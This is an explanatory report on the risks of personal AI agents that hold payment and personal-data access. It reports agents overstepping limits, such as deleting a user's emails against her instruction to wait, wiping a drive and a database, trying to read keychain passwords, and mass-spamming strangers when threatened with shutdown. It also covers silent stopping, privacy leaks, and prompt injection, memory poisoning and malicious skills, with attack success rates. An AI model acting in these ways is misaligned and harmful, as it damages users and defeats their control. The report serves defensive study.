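# Which Tasks AI Agents with Access to Payments and Personal Data Can Safely Do Without Guardrails

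## What these agents can do and what counts as a guardrail

A personal AI agent is a computer program that carries out tasks for someone inside that person's own accounts. It can read their email, sign in to websites as them, fill in forms, book travel and make payments. It uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and then waits for the next message, an agent chooses and carries out one action after another towards a goal the person has set, using tools such as a browser, a mail connection or a payment card. Engineers have not settled on a definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives a similar working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user.

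Agents became consumer products quickly. Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*, published before the 2025 launches, described the agents of the day as mostly fit for monotonous work such as writing code and filing expense reports. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its agents, which it calls dots, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. In one everyday use described in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. That job needs access to the user's purchases and includes a check, the user's approval. Which jobs need such a check depends on mechanics that are easiest to see in a smaller errand.

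### One errand, step by step

Suppose someone types: "Find a birthday present for my sister under $60 and have it sent."

The message goes first to the harness, the ordinary software around the model. The harness combines the request, the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools and perhaps some notes from earlier sessions, such as that the sister has taken up pottery, into a block of text. The model processes this block and produces more text. Some of that text may be a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and its inputs in a fixed format that the harness recognises. Here the call is a web search for pottery gifts. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the block, the model processes the longer block and produces the next call, and the cycle repeats. OpenAI described the same loop for an earlier agent that used a screen, mouse and keyboard. It clicked,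 scrolled and typed until it judged the task complete or needed the user.

The agent opens a few product pages and finds a glazing kit for $54. At the checkout, postage adds $8, bringing the total to $62, and the model has to guess whether "under $60" included postage. Suppose it takes the cautious option and picks a $45 set of tools instead. The user never gave the sister's address, so the agent searches the user's email and finds one in an old message about a house move. It signs in to the shop with the user's account, fills in the address and a gift note, and reaches the payment page.

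The payment step varies by product. A Dots agent can pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which reached US subscribers to the Pro plan in November 2026. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The wallet then charges a payment token, a substitute number that hides the real card number. A home-built agent with the card number in a file can place the order with one more tool call, without pausing for approval.

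Nearly all of these steps were reading. Only a few were external actions, meaning actions that change something outside the agent's own workspace or send information out of it: signing in, giving the shop the sister's address, and placing the order. But browsing can also send information out. Opening a web page sends a request to whoever runs the site, and the web address can contain private data. The Frontier Model Forum describes link checks that developers have built for this reason.

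### Where the access comes from

The user typed one sentence, but the agent could act on it only because of access the user had granted earlier, mostly for other purposes.

Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that since 2 December a dot has been able to sign in to websites with the user's approval, using logins from ChatGPT's own password manager, a connected 1Password vault or the password manager on a phone. OpenAI says the model never sees a password that comes from 1Password, and Meta makes a similar promise about its own agent, Muse. This protects the password much more than the account, because an agent signed in to a shop can do most of what the customer can do there.

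A login that the user approved for the birthday present may still be open next week, when the agent is doing something else. When a site accepts a login, it leaves a cookie in the browser, a small file that lets the site recognise that browser next time. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* explains that OpenAI's cloud browser keeps these cookies but not the username and password. The signed-in session carries over to future tasks until it expires, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

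Email and calendars usually work differently. The user presses "allow" on the mail provider's page, and the provider issues a permission token that the agent's software presents in place of a password. A token can limit what the agent may do. For example, Meta lets people choose whether Muse may only read their mail or may also send it. But read access generally covers the whole mailbox, and in the errand the agent opened years of correspondence to find one address.

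Many people save a card with shops they use often, so an agent that can sign in to their account at one of these shops may be able to spend money even if they never gave it a card.

Agents also have memory, the notes they keep between sessions, which is how the agent knew about the pottery. Meta gives the example of Muse recalling friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner invitations. A dot shares memories with ChatGPT, and Xcelcor quotes OpenAI's statement that users cannot currently view or delete individual dot memories. Turning off sharing does not delete the memories the dot already has. Memory gives an agent access to private facts during unrelated tasks, though few people would think of this as access they have granted.

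### OpenClaw, Muse and dots

This report refers often to three agents. OpenClaw is free, open-source software that began as a hobby project. People install it on their own machines and give it orders through WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord or Slack. According to *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), by Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, it inherits by default the privileges of the user account that installs it, so it can open any file that person can open, including stored keys, permission tokens and session data. It can also run commands on the computer and send messages to anyone its owner can reach on a connected channel.

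Muse, Meta's agent for the general public, runs in Meta's cloud on a virtual machine that other people's agents can't access. It can use a browser, fill in forms, work in connected apps and email, use stored logins, and pay with a one-time card from Link, a wallet run by the payments company Stripe. Meta says Muse asks the user before it sends an email or buys anything.

OpenAI launched its personal AI agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, each dot has its own computer, works across the apps its user connects and starts with what ChatGPT remembers about that user. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling, travel arrangements, budgeting and programming among a dot's jobs. OpenAI requires the user to take over for a few actions, such as transferring money or changing a password.

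### What counts as a guardrail

People use the word "guardrail" for things that work quite differently, which causes some confusion. IMDA writes of guardrails at the "prompt layer", which are written instructions to the model such as "always ask before you buy". OpenClaw's developers also call instructions in prompts guardrails, but warn in their documentation that these are "soft guidance only". A narrower meaning is more useful here. A guardrail is a limit or check, beyond the model's own trained judgement, that narrows, delays or stops what an agent does.

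Access limits are guardrails set before the agent starts work, such as a read-only email token or a card with a $60 cap. They hold whatever the model produces, because the mail provider will not send a message for a token that lacks permission to send, and the card issuer will decline a $62 order. Action checks are guardrails applied just before the agent acts, either by asking the user for approval or by running an automatic filter that inspects the action. Muse's email settings offer both kinds of guardrail. The user can withhold permission to send, which is an access limit, or grant it and require a confirmation before each message, which is an action check.

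OpenAI's cloud browser also has both kinds. By default, it asks the user before opening a new website. The user can instead let ChatGPT review each address and ask only about those that seem unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. The user can also block particular sites in advance. These settings are separate from the approval of consequential actions, so allowing the agent to open a shop's website does not authorize a purchase there.

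Developers train models to treat security as a priority, and some train them to rank instructions, so that a system's own instructions outweigh text from strangers. This training probably prevents a good deal of harm, but this report doesn't count it as a guardrail, because it shapes the model's own judgement, which guardrails exist to back up. If the model is confused about whose instructions it is following, its learned caution may fail too. For a similar reason, IMDA advises people to enforce approvals through the surrounding software wherever they can, since the model may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt.

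Some protections are hard to classify. An automatic filter is often a second AI model, and it will miss some attacks. It still counts as an action check because it sits outside the agent, but the Frontier Model Forum rightly separates such probabilistic controls from deterministic ones, like a block on network access, that do not depend on a model's prediction. A company's wording can also make it unclear which kind of protection a user is getting. OpenAI describes dots as "designed to ask" before a payment or booking, which could mean that outside software enforces a pause or that the model has been trained to ask. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) includes a separate check before dots act among its safeguards, which suggests that training is not the only protection.

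### Two senses of "without guardrails"

If a capped card is a guardrail, then "without guardrails" can mean two things, and people slide between them.

Strictly speaking, an unguarded agent is one that can use all the access it holds, with nothing to limit or check it. OpenClaw's default setup for a single owner comes close. It runs commands on the owner's computer without approval prompts, and the sandbox, a sealed-off area for risky operations, stays off until the owner turns it on. OpenClaw's developers call the missing prompts "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". The setup still has some protection, since by default the program ignores direct messages from a stranger until the owner approves the sender. This restricts who can give the agent orders, but not how it carries out the owner's orders or what it reads on the web while doing so.

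In the loose sense of "without guardrails", nobody approves the agent's actions, but its access is narrow. This is probably what most people have in mind when they want an agent to "just do it". For the birthday errand, the agent might get a $60 prepaid card, a fresh browser with no saved logins, no email connection, and the sister's address typed in by the user. It buys the present without asking. At worst, the $60 is gone and a stranger has the address and the gift note. If the same model gets the same instruction along with the full mailbox, the signed-in shop accounts, the user's real card and the files on the laptop, the worst case includes most of what those accounts allow, even though the task is the same.

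The Frontier Model Forum states as a general rule that the potential damage from a failure "scales directly" with the permissions a user has granted. The rule is based on reasoning about how the systems work, not on measurement. "Directly" may be too simple, since one permission to send email can matter more than ten permissions to read. Still, it is hard to dispute that broader permissions increase the potential damage, so whether an agent can safely buy a present depends on what else it can access. This report therefore keeps the strict and loose senses separate from here on.

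Companies seem to be moving toward the loose sense. Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually "delegate purchases entirely to their agent", within spending limits, product categories or time periods that they set beforehand. Users would then stop approving each purchase and rely more on an access limit.

### How harm gets in

Most of what the agent read during the errand was untrusted content, meaning anything that someone other than its user could have written, such as product pages, customer reviews and incoming emails. Nearly all such text is harmless, but the definition covers all of it because the agent has no certain way to pick out the rest. Allowing only the owner to message the agent doesn't help much. The developers of OpenClaw warn that a web page, email or attachment can also carry hostile instructions.

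Prompt injection is text placed in untrusted content that the agent mistakes for instructions and follows. It works because the model receives the user's request and a stranger's web page in the same block of text and has no reliable way to tell which words to obey. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions, and the user's email agent follows them, gathering sensitive messages from the inbox and forwarding them to the attacker. On the birthday errand, an attacker might hide instructions in a review of the glazing kit. In a passage quoted by Xcelcor, OpenAI acknowledges that its defences reduce this risk but "do not eliminate it".

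An agent can cause harm in three ways. An outsider can steer it. It can also make a mistake, such as posting the present to a flat the sister left two years ago or reading "under $60" as the price before postage, and small mistakes can compound over a long chain of steps. Finally, it can do exactly what its user asked when the request was unwise. For example, an agent told to buy from the cheapest site may find a fake shop and pay it.

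Guardrails work better against some of these routes than others. An approval request can catch an error or a hijacked purchase if the user reads it carefully, but it is a weak defence against the user's own bad idea, because the same user approves it. The $60 cap limits the money lost in all three cases but does not keep the contents of the mailbox private.

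## Harm without an attacker: mistakes, overreach and oversharing

An agent can harm its user even when nobody is attacking it. It can buy or book the wrong thing, do more than the user asked, or share personal details the job didn't require. It can also stop working while the user believes it is still running.

### How small errors add up

An errand like the birthday present may take an agent 50 steps, counting every search, page and click. Suppose the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step spoils the errand. If the errors are independent, the agent has a 0.99^50, or about 61%, chance of finishing without a mistake. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, that chance rises to about 95%.

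Shopping tests show the same effect. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 agents 291 jobs in a simulated shop and takeaway service, such as ordering a group meal within a budget, with five or six coupons to choose from. The best agent, GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, chose suitable items in 83.8% of jobs, met the coupon and budget rules in 83.8%, presented its plan properly in 92.4% and reported the prices correctly in 90.4%. It did all four in only 61.2% of jobs, close to the 58.7% expected if the errors were independent. Many of the failures would have cost the customer little, since a job failed if the agent missed the best coupon or spent less than the range the customer had named.

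Over a long errand, though, one error often leads to others. An agent that picks up the sister's old address at step 12 may copy it through the next 38 steps. An old address produces no error message, and agents are much better at recovering from errors that do. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *AgentPrivArena*, ran five agents on working email, chat and calendar software. In at least 93% of the tasks where a tool call failed, the agent went on to complete an action.

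Errors also cluster in particular tasks. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran each of 936 tasks five times to see whether agents would disclose private details. Claude Opus 5 did so in 32.5% of the tasks on the first run. If every run of every task had carried that risk, about 86% of the tasks would have leaked at least once in five runs. The actual figure was 46%, because leaks tended to recur in the same tasks. An errand that has gone well several times will therefore probably keep going well as long as nothing about it changes.

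Some errors do more harm than others. An agent that misreads a page may only need to read it again, and just three steps of the birthday errand were external actions. If each step is 99% reliable, the chance that at least one of those three goes wrong is about 3%, compared with 39% for at least one error anywhere in the errand. The chance of real harm probably lies somewhere between, since a misread page can lead to a wrong order.

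### Buying and booking the wrong thing

*Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) discusses a request to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended in an email. Even without an attacker, the agent may open a message from a different Bob or mix up the dates in a long thread. If it mixes up the dates, the booking site accepts a booking for the wrong week because the booking itself is valid.

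Mistakes often happen when the agent fills a gap in the request with an assumption. In *CARTBench* (2026), a test of shopping advice, every model sometimes treated unknown preferences or needs as settled. In *PAUSE* (2026), strong models handled shopping tasks well overall but did noticeably worse on quantity and size, vouchers and the remaining balance. Better navigation doesn't eliminate these mistakes. *HarnessX* (2026) describes an automatic process for improving the software around a model. In a simulated shop, the process first reduced endless searching and page-turning. Of the failures that remained, the largest group, 46%, came from choosing the wrong product.

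Agents can make odd choices even when the best option is clear. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four and shuffled their positions, prices and ratings. When the listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheaper one about 9% of the time. GPT-4.1 also strongly favoured the first column, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle two, and telling an agent to ignore position made no significant difference. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, a change that a customer would have had no way of noticing.

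Microsoft researchers found a costlier habit, accepting the first offer, in a simulated market where agents acted for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searched for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. When the researchers raised the number of search results from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that agents with more results talk to more unsuitable businesses and then accept an early, poor offer from one of them. One of the main reasons to use an agent for shopping is that it can compare more options than a person has patience for, and these results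 weaken that reason.

Newer models have replaced all of those in the two 2025 studies, so the studies' exact rates are weak evidence about today's agents. The results from Li and colleagues are a better guide, though OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.5 as well. The newest models that Allouah and colleagues tested almost never broke an explicit instruction about budget, colour or brand, but all of them strongly favoured products in certain positions when the request left the choice open. That pattern may last longer than the exact rates. An agent told to reorder a particular printer cartridge has much less room to go wrong than one told to find "a good printer".

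### Doing more than the user asked

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected OpenClaw to her email. She asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her much larger real inbox filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. OpenClaw then compacted the session, replacing the earlier text with a shorter version, and by Yue's account her instruction to wait was lost. The agent began deleting emails, and she could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and killed its processes.

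Reports of the damage differ. Windows Central reports hundreds of deleted emails, and Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, reports more than 200. Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* says the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page records only an attempt to delete. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* mentions files deleted from her Mac, which matches none of the other accounts and is probably an error. Yue's quoted posts describe the deletion but don't give a number. A few hundred emails seems the most likely figure.

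The task was only to read and suggest, so OpenClaw could have done all of it with a read-only email token, which would have prevented it from deleting anything. Instead, the only safeguard was an instruction in the same text that the software was shortening. The agent later told Yue that it had saved a "hard rule" in its memory to get approval first. The instruction may be less likely to be lost there, but the model could still fail to follow it. Compaction may not fully explain what happened, either. Yue had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but she said she might have missed one.

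Watching an agent closely doesn't always help. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026) describes how Cursor, an AI coding tool, deleted the database of a car-rental software company in nine seconds while the founder looked on. It also describes a photographer in Greece who asked a Google coding agent to sort his files, and the agent wiped the drive.

An agent can also overreach by trying too hard to finish a task. In an experiment that The Register reported in May 2026, the mathematician Hannah Fry and two colleagues gave an OpenClaw agent a credit card, social media access and a series of jobs. According to Claw Times, the agent first complained to a London council about a pothole. It found the right address but signed the letter with Fry's real name, which she had not authorised. Its next job was to buy 50 paperclips. It found a good price, but the shop's anti-bot system blocked the purchase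 and the agent kept trying. Each attempt sent the whole session history back to the model, and the model fees passed $100. Fry puts the figure at "hundreds of dollars". A spending limit on the credit card would not have helped, because the money went on model fees and no shop ever charged the card.

The agent's last job was to sell novelty mugs. It opened an online shop and began promoting it. When the team warned that they would switch it off unless it made a sale by morning, it flooded inboxes and social media with advertisements, and wrote to the Science Museum and a technology journalist. Nobody had told it how to promote the mugs, and nobody had told it to leave strangers alone. (The agent also leaked its passwords, but only after the team staged a deception, so that belongs with attacks.)

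An obstacle can lead an agent to try to use access that nobody meant it to use. In *I Gave My AI Agent $25*, Jozefiak describes loading $25 onto a virtual card and asking his agent to buy him a present. Amazon's Polish site would not let the agent check out as a guest, so it tried to read the passwords stored in his computer's keychain. The computer's encryption stopped it. The $25 limit did not protect his passwords, which were within the agent's reach only because it was running on his computer.

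These are anecdotes, and people share disasters more readily than dull successes, but controlled tests also find milder versions of the same behaviour. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), GPT-OSS 20B, a small model that anyone can download, made 15.3% of its additions to the basket before the customer had confirmed them. Adding an item to a basket costs nothing, but acting without confirmation at the payment page would be expensive.

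### Passing on details the job did not need

Whether a disclosure does harm depends on who receives the information and why. The shop needs the sister's address to deliver the present, but the address doesn't belong in a product review. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this contextual integrity, the idea that information should flow in ways that fit the setting it came from. Researchers test agents against it by giving them a job and the information it needs, mixed with private details it doesn't need.

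Guo and colleagues did this with 12 combinations of model and agent software, working across email, documents, calendars, booking sites and payment apps. In one task, a member of an HR team asks the agent to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. GPT-6 Astra found the candidate's background check while gathering the facts and included details from it in the message. Agents disclosed at least one protected detail in 32.5% to 94.4% of the 936 tasks. The lowest rate was for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and the highest was for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. The same agents completed at least 93% of the tasks, so doing the job well did not prevent leaks. The agent software also made a difference, since Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of the tasks when it ran in OpenClaw.

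These are stress-test figures, and everyday rates are surely lower, because the researchers kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked information and worded the requests to invite oversharing, for instance by asking for a self-contained briefing. Some agents also avoid leaks that others make. *Capable but Careless* (2026) gives examples in which Claude Opus 4.7 finished a job without disclosing information that a different agent had leaked.

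Agents leak information less often when it looks like a secret. On average, the agents Guo and colleagues tested leaked credit card details 17.1% of the time and US Social Security numbers 29.4% of the time, compared with 76.5% for booking details and 84.7% for personal preferences. A leaked booking can still have worse consequences than a leaked card number, because a bank can replace the number within days, but nobody can take back the news that a house will be empty next week.

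*AgentDAM*, an older study by Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025), gave agents 246 tasks on copies of real websites and found leak rates of 12% to 46% with models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 generation. The results from Guo and colleagues describe current agents better. Their leak rates are higher, but their tasks were also much harder, so the difference doesn't mean agents have become worse. *AgentDAM* still helps explain which tasks lead to leaks, because an agent can give away more when it writes more. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a Reddit post, and in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wishlist.

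Agents can also reveal personal information through their clicks. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) ran shopping agents 1,080 times on the live Amazon and eBay sites. In their example, a customer wants glucose test strips, and the customer's messages also mention a divorce. The agent might type "recently divorced" into the search box or click on a filter for divorce party supplies, and the shop can record both. In the tests, clicking and scrolling revealed irrelevant personal facts five times as often as typing did. That ratio is approximate because an AI model judged what an onlooker could infer from the clicks, and the agents used older OpenAI models. In the study, removing the irrelevant details beforehand raised task success by up to 17.9%.

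Asking an agent to be discreet works less well than checking its messages before they are sent. In Wang and Zhang's tests, a general instruction to respect privacy lowered the average leak rate only from 46.8% to 43.0%. A separate AI model that inspected outgoing messages and removed or generalised private details lowered it to 17.8%, with almost no loss of helpfulness. More detailed instructions may do better. When Zharmagambetov and colleagues told agents which kinds of information were sensitive and gave them worked examples, the number of tasks in which at least one model leaked fell from 162 to 73, but the agents then refused some harmless requests.

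Asking an agent whether sharing a detail would be appropriate can be a poor guide to whether it would share it. Zharmagambetov and colleagues conclude that asking makes models look more careful than they are, but their evidence is weaker than it seems, because the behaviour scores in their comparison match the task-success scores elsewhere in the paper. When the paper's privacy scores are used instead, the gap is still large for GPT-4o, which gave the discreet answer 91.5% of the time and acted discreetly 63.8% of the time. The two Llama models behaved better than their answers suggested.

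Consumer products have had such failures too. In September 2026, Katie Paul of Reuters reported that one agent had got around its guardrails and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos. Her report drew on internal posts by Meta employees who were testing Muse.

### Stopping without telling the user

Another Meta employee asked Muse to watch for tickets and other items that sell out quickly. According to Paul, Muse stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, silently ignored other errors, and sometimes switched the monitoring off for no apparent reason. Meta did not respond to Reuters' request for comment on these incidents. A few employees' posts aren't enough to establish how common such failures were, and some testers were delighted. One called Muse "the third participant" in a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia because it had helped so much with the logistics.

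Paul gives no cause for the ticket failure, but the agent may have lost access to the page. An agent that monitors a page usually loads it at intervals. If the login expires between visits, or the site starts asking for proof that the visitor is human, the agent receives a page with no tickets, which can look much like a page where tickets have not yet gone on sale. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, posted that Muse kept logging him out during the tests, sometimes several times within a few minutes.

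Agents also give up partway through a purchase. In the open-weight shopping tests, Qwen3.5-35B made a median of 66 tool calls on complicated baskets and still abandoned four of 17. One of the weaker models in the Microsoft market sometimes ended its session without paying for what it had chosen. A customer who can't see the logs, as the researchers could, might not find out that a purchase failed until nothing arrives.

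Guardrails such as access limits and approval requests are little use when an agent stops working, because there is no action to block. The user needs some sign that the work is continuing, such as a short report at fixed times, so that a missing report shows that the agent may have stopped. How much this matters depends on the deadline and on what the user would otherwise have done. Someone loses little if an agent stops looking for a cheaper television, but someone who relies on it to renew their car insurance, and takes the date off their own calendar, could end up driving uninsured.

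## How outsiders take control of an agent

An attacker can get an agent to read their text by emailing its user, writing a product review, or running a website that the agent visits. The attacker doesn't need the user's password, because the agent is already signed in and the attacker only has to change what it does next.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell whose words it is reading

The harness adds markers to the text it sends to the model to show where the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of a tool call begin and end. In training, the model learns to treat these parts differently, so it usually acts on the request and uses a web page as information. But the markers are also just text, and the model's output depends on all of the text together. Nothing inside the model stops the words on a web page from affecting the next tool call. An agent couldn't choose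 a product from a shop's listings if they had no effect on its tool calls.

Ordinary software can keep commands separate from data. When someone types a name into a web form, a well-built program passes the name to its database separately from the command, so the database never runs the name as a command, whatever it contains. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lists this separation among the long-established protections that OpenClaw and similar agents lack.

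Many errands require an agent to follow instructions from people other than its user. An agent returning a jacket has to follow the shop's returns page, and an agent that answers a club's email is supposed to do some of what the members ask. Training the model to ignore all such instructions would prevent it from doing these errands. The model therefore has to judge which requests fit what its user wanted, and it sometimes judges wrongly.

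The agent also cannot avoid reading hostile text. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) planted marked text for agents to find and tracked it through 950 runs with five models. The text reached every model, and the models differed only in what happened afterwards.

### From hostile text to a payment or a leak

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the week's invoices, and the user's inbox includes an email from a fraudster. The agent will read that email because invoices arrive by email. It will pay the fraudster only if the model treats the email's text as part of the task and the agent has a payment method that works for that payment. The fraudster controls only the text, and the user had already given the agent access to the payment method.

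Leaking data takes even less access, since an agent can send data out just by opening a web page. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes tests in which research agents held a fictional user's name, email address and employee number while they read web pages containing planted text. Some attacks were designed to make the agent open a web address containing those details, and others to change its answer or make it open the same page repeatedly. In one successful attack, the agent correctly answered a question about the history of a drug, then told the user to verify the sources at a website the attacker had chosen. Since the answer was right, the user would have had little reason to distrust the link.

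Gray Swan, which sells security testing for agents, argues that users can't protect themselves from an attack they can't see. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but the drug example supports it.

### Attacks that outlast the session

Text on a web page usually stops affecting an agent once the session ends, unless the agent has stored some of it. Memory poisoning means planting false facts or instructions in what the agent stores, so that they affect later sessions. OpenClaw loads its memory, its profile of the owner and its operating rules at the start of every session, and the agent can rewrite these files. If a hostile email leads it to save a false note on Monday, it will still load that note on Friday, even if the owner has deleted the email, and the note will look like any other.

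In one example from *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), an attacker gets a business owner's agent to record that the owner regularly refunds recent charges. Later, a casual request for the usual refunds leads the agent to refund customers in bulk without asking for confirmation. The same agent had asked for confirmation before the false memory was added. In another example, the attacker adds a false backup location to the owner's profile, and the agent later uploads login keys to it. The agent still handles the keys as sensitive, but it treats the destination as one the owner has approved.

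Malicious add-ons also persist, because they stay installed until somebody removes them, and a user who is happy with the results has no reason to do so. OpenClaw's add-ons, called "skills", are packages of written instructions that may include scripts, which are small programs. The model reads the instructions and may refuse to follow them, but the scripts run directly on the owner's computer, usually without the model reading them first. One skill that Wang and colleagues built looked up the location of an internet address, as advertised, while its script deleted the agent's whole workspace in the background. Niu and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's official marketplace.

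### A live test on OpenClaw

Wang and colleagues measured these attacks by running OpenClaw on a Mac Mini connected to Gmail, Stripe and local files. The researchers owned every account and email address involved. Stripe ran in test mode, so no money moved, but the agent did send emails and delete files.

The researchers designed 12 harm scenarios. Six were leaks of login keys, customer records, the owner's location, a passport scan, confidential work emails and psychiatric notes. In the other six, the agent would do something hard to undo: refund customers, cancel their subscriptions, permanently delete emails, wipe its own workspace, send an email ending a contract, or send one giving the attacker control of a cloud account.

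The researchers tested each of four models on 88 cases, 12 without poisoning and 76 with it. Of the poisoned cases, 24 used false memories or false context in the current conversation, 26 altered the agent's profile and rules, and 26 used malicious skills. In most poisoned cases, the researchers planted the poison in one session and triggered it in another. They ran the tests five times and averaged the attack success rate, which is the share of cases in which the agent carried out the harmful action.

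| Type of poisoning | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| False memory or context | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% | 74.4% |
| Altered profile or rules | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 64.3% |
| Malicious skill | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 68.3% |

The researchers counted a case as a successful defence if the agent refused, asked for confirmation, asked for missing information or did nothing. The rates therefore cover only cases in which the agent went ahead without checking. An owner who approves requests without reading them would fall victim to more attacks than the table suggests. No outside software forced the agent to ask for confirmation, so these requests also depended on the model's own judgement.

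The test favored the attacker by delivering its prompts over Telegram, a channel owners use. To plant false memories and rules, the researchers told the agent to record them, and the models accepted between 87.5% and 100% of the false memories. These rates are less alarming because an agent is supposed to write down what its owner tells it. A stranger would have to get the same note recorded by sending an email, and the study did not measure how often that would work. The rates for poisoned memory and rules are best read as a measure of the danger once an attacker can already give the agent instructions.

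The results for skills don't need that caveat, because people do install skills that strangers wrote. Claude Opus 4.6 followed malicious written instructions in a skill only 3.3% of the time, but it ran the hidden scripts every time, so its caution about text gave little protection against code it didn't read. GPT-5.4 occasionally read a script first and refused, so it ran them 77.1% of the time.

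Wang and colleagues tried three defences on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that had done worst under poisoning. With no defence, poisoning attacks succeeded 87.7% of the time on average. Adding safety facts to the agent's memory, such as a note that refunds are irreversible, lowered this to 49.6%, and adding safety rules to its instructions lowered it to 59.9%. A skill containing a checklist to go through before each action lowered it most, to about 30%, though malicious skills still succeeded 63.8% of the time. The researchers had to load the checklist at the start of the session, because the agent rarely used it when it was only installed.

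A fourth defence, file protection, was an instruction to the agent to be wary of changing its memory and profile and to wait for the owner's approval. Averaged over the four models, it cut the share of planted changes that got through from 87% to 5%. It also blocked most legitimate updates, such as a new contact's details. The agents had saved all of these without the defence, but saved only 0.5% to 13.2% with it, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent that learns from experience must remain vulnerable to poisoning. That may be too strong, since an owner available to approve the good updates would presumably have rescued many of them, though with frequent interruptions.

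All four defences were written instructions to the model. None was an access limit or an approval step enforced by other software, so the study provides little evidence of how well those would have worked.

### Changing the software around the model

Niu and colleagues ran 406 attack tasks on OpenClaw and two related agents, NemoClaw and SeClaw, with five models. The agent software was real, but the Google accounts were simulated. The researchers planted fake credentials with unique markers, then searched nine places where they might turn up, including outgoing messages, memory and log files. The overall attack success rate ranged from 20% to 70%, depending on the combination of agent and model.

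SeClaw is a slimmed-down OpenClaw with extra defences. With GPT-5.4, attacks succeeded 70% of the time on OpenClaw and 22% on SeClaw. Part of the improvement came from removing features. For example, SeClaw does not load the plugins bundled with skills, so an attacker can't use them. Plugins are add-ons that run inside the agent's program with all of its privileges, and malicious ones succeeded 100% of the time on every set-up without hardening, whichever model was in use. Removing plugins is a real loss to people who depend on them, but it doesn't affect someone who only wants a birthday present ordered.

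The extra defences helped other models much less. Claude Opus 4.6 was already near 22% on all three agents and gained almost nothing from SeClaw. Gemini 3 Flash improved only slightly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro became more vulnerable to prompt injection and to attacks on stored files. So a user can't judge an agent's safety from its software or its model alone.

### Repeated attempts

Gray Swan also tested prompt injection against Muse Spark, a model Meta released in April 2026, and three rival models. For each harmful goal, it used attacks from a set of strong ones and counted the goal as reached if at least one attack worked. Meta published the results.

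| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 6.7% | 31.8% | 66.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 9.4% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.0% | 9.4% | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 2.2% | 21.7% |

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For Gemini, where p was 1.0%, this gives about 63% after 100 attempts. The measured figure was lower, at 45.5%, probably because attacks succeed early on some goals and almost never on others.

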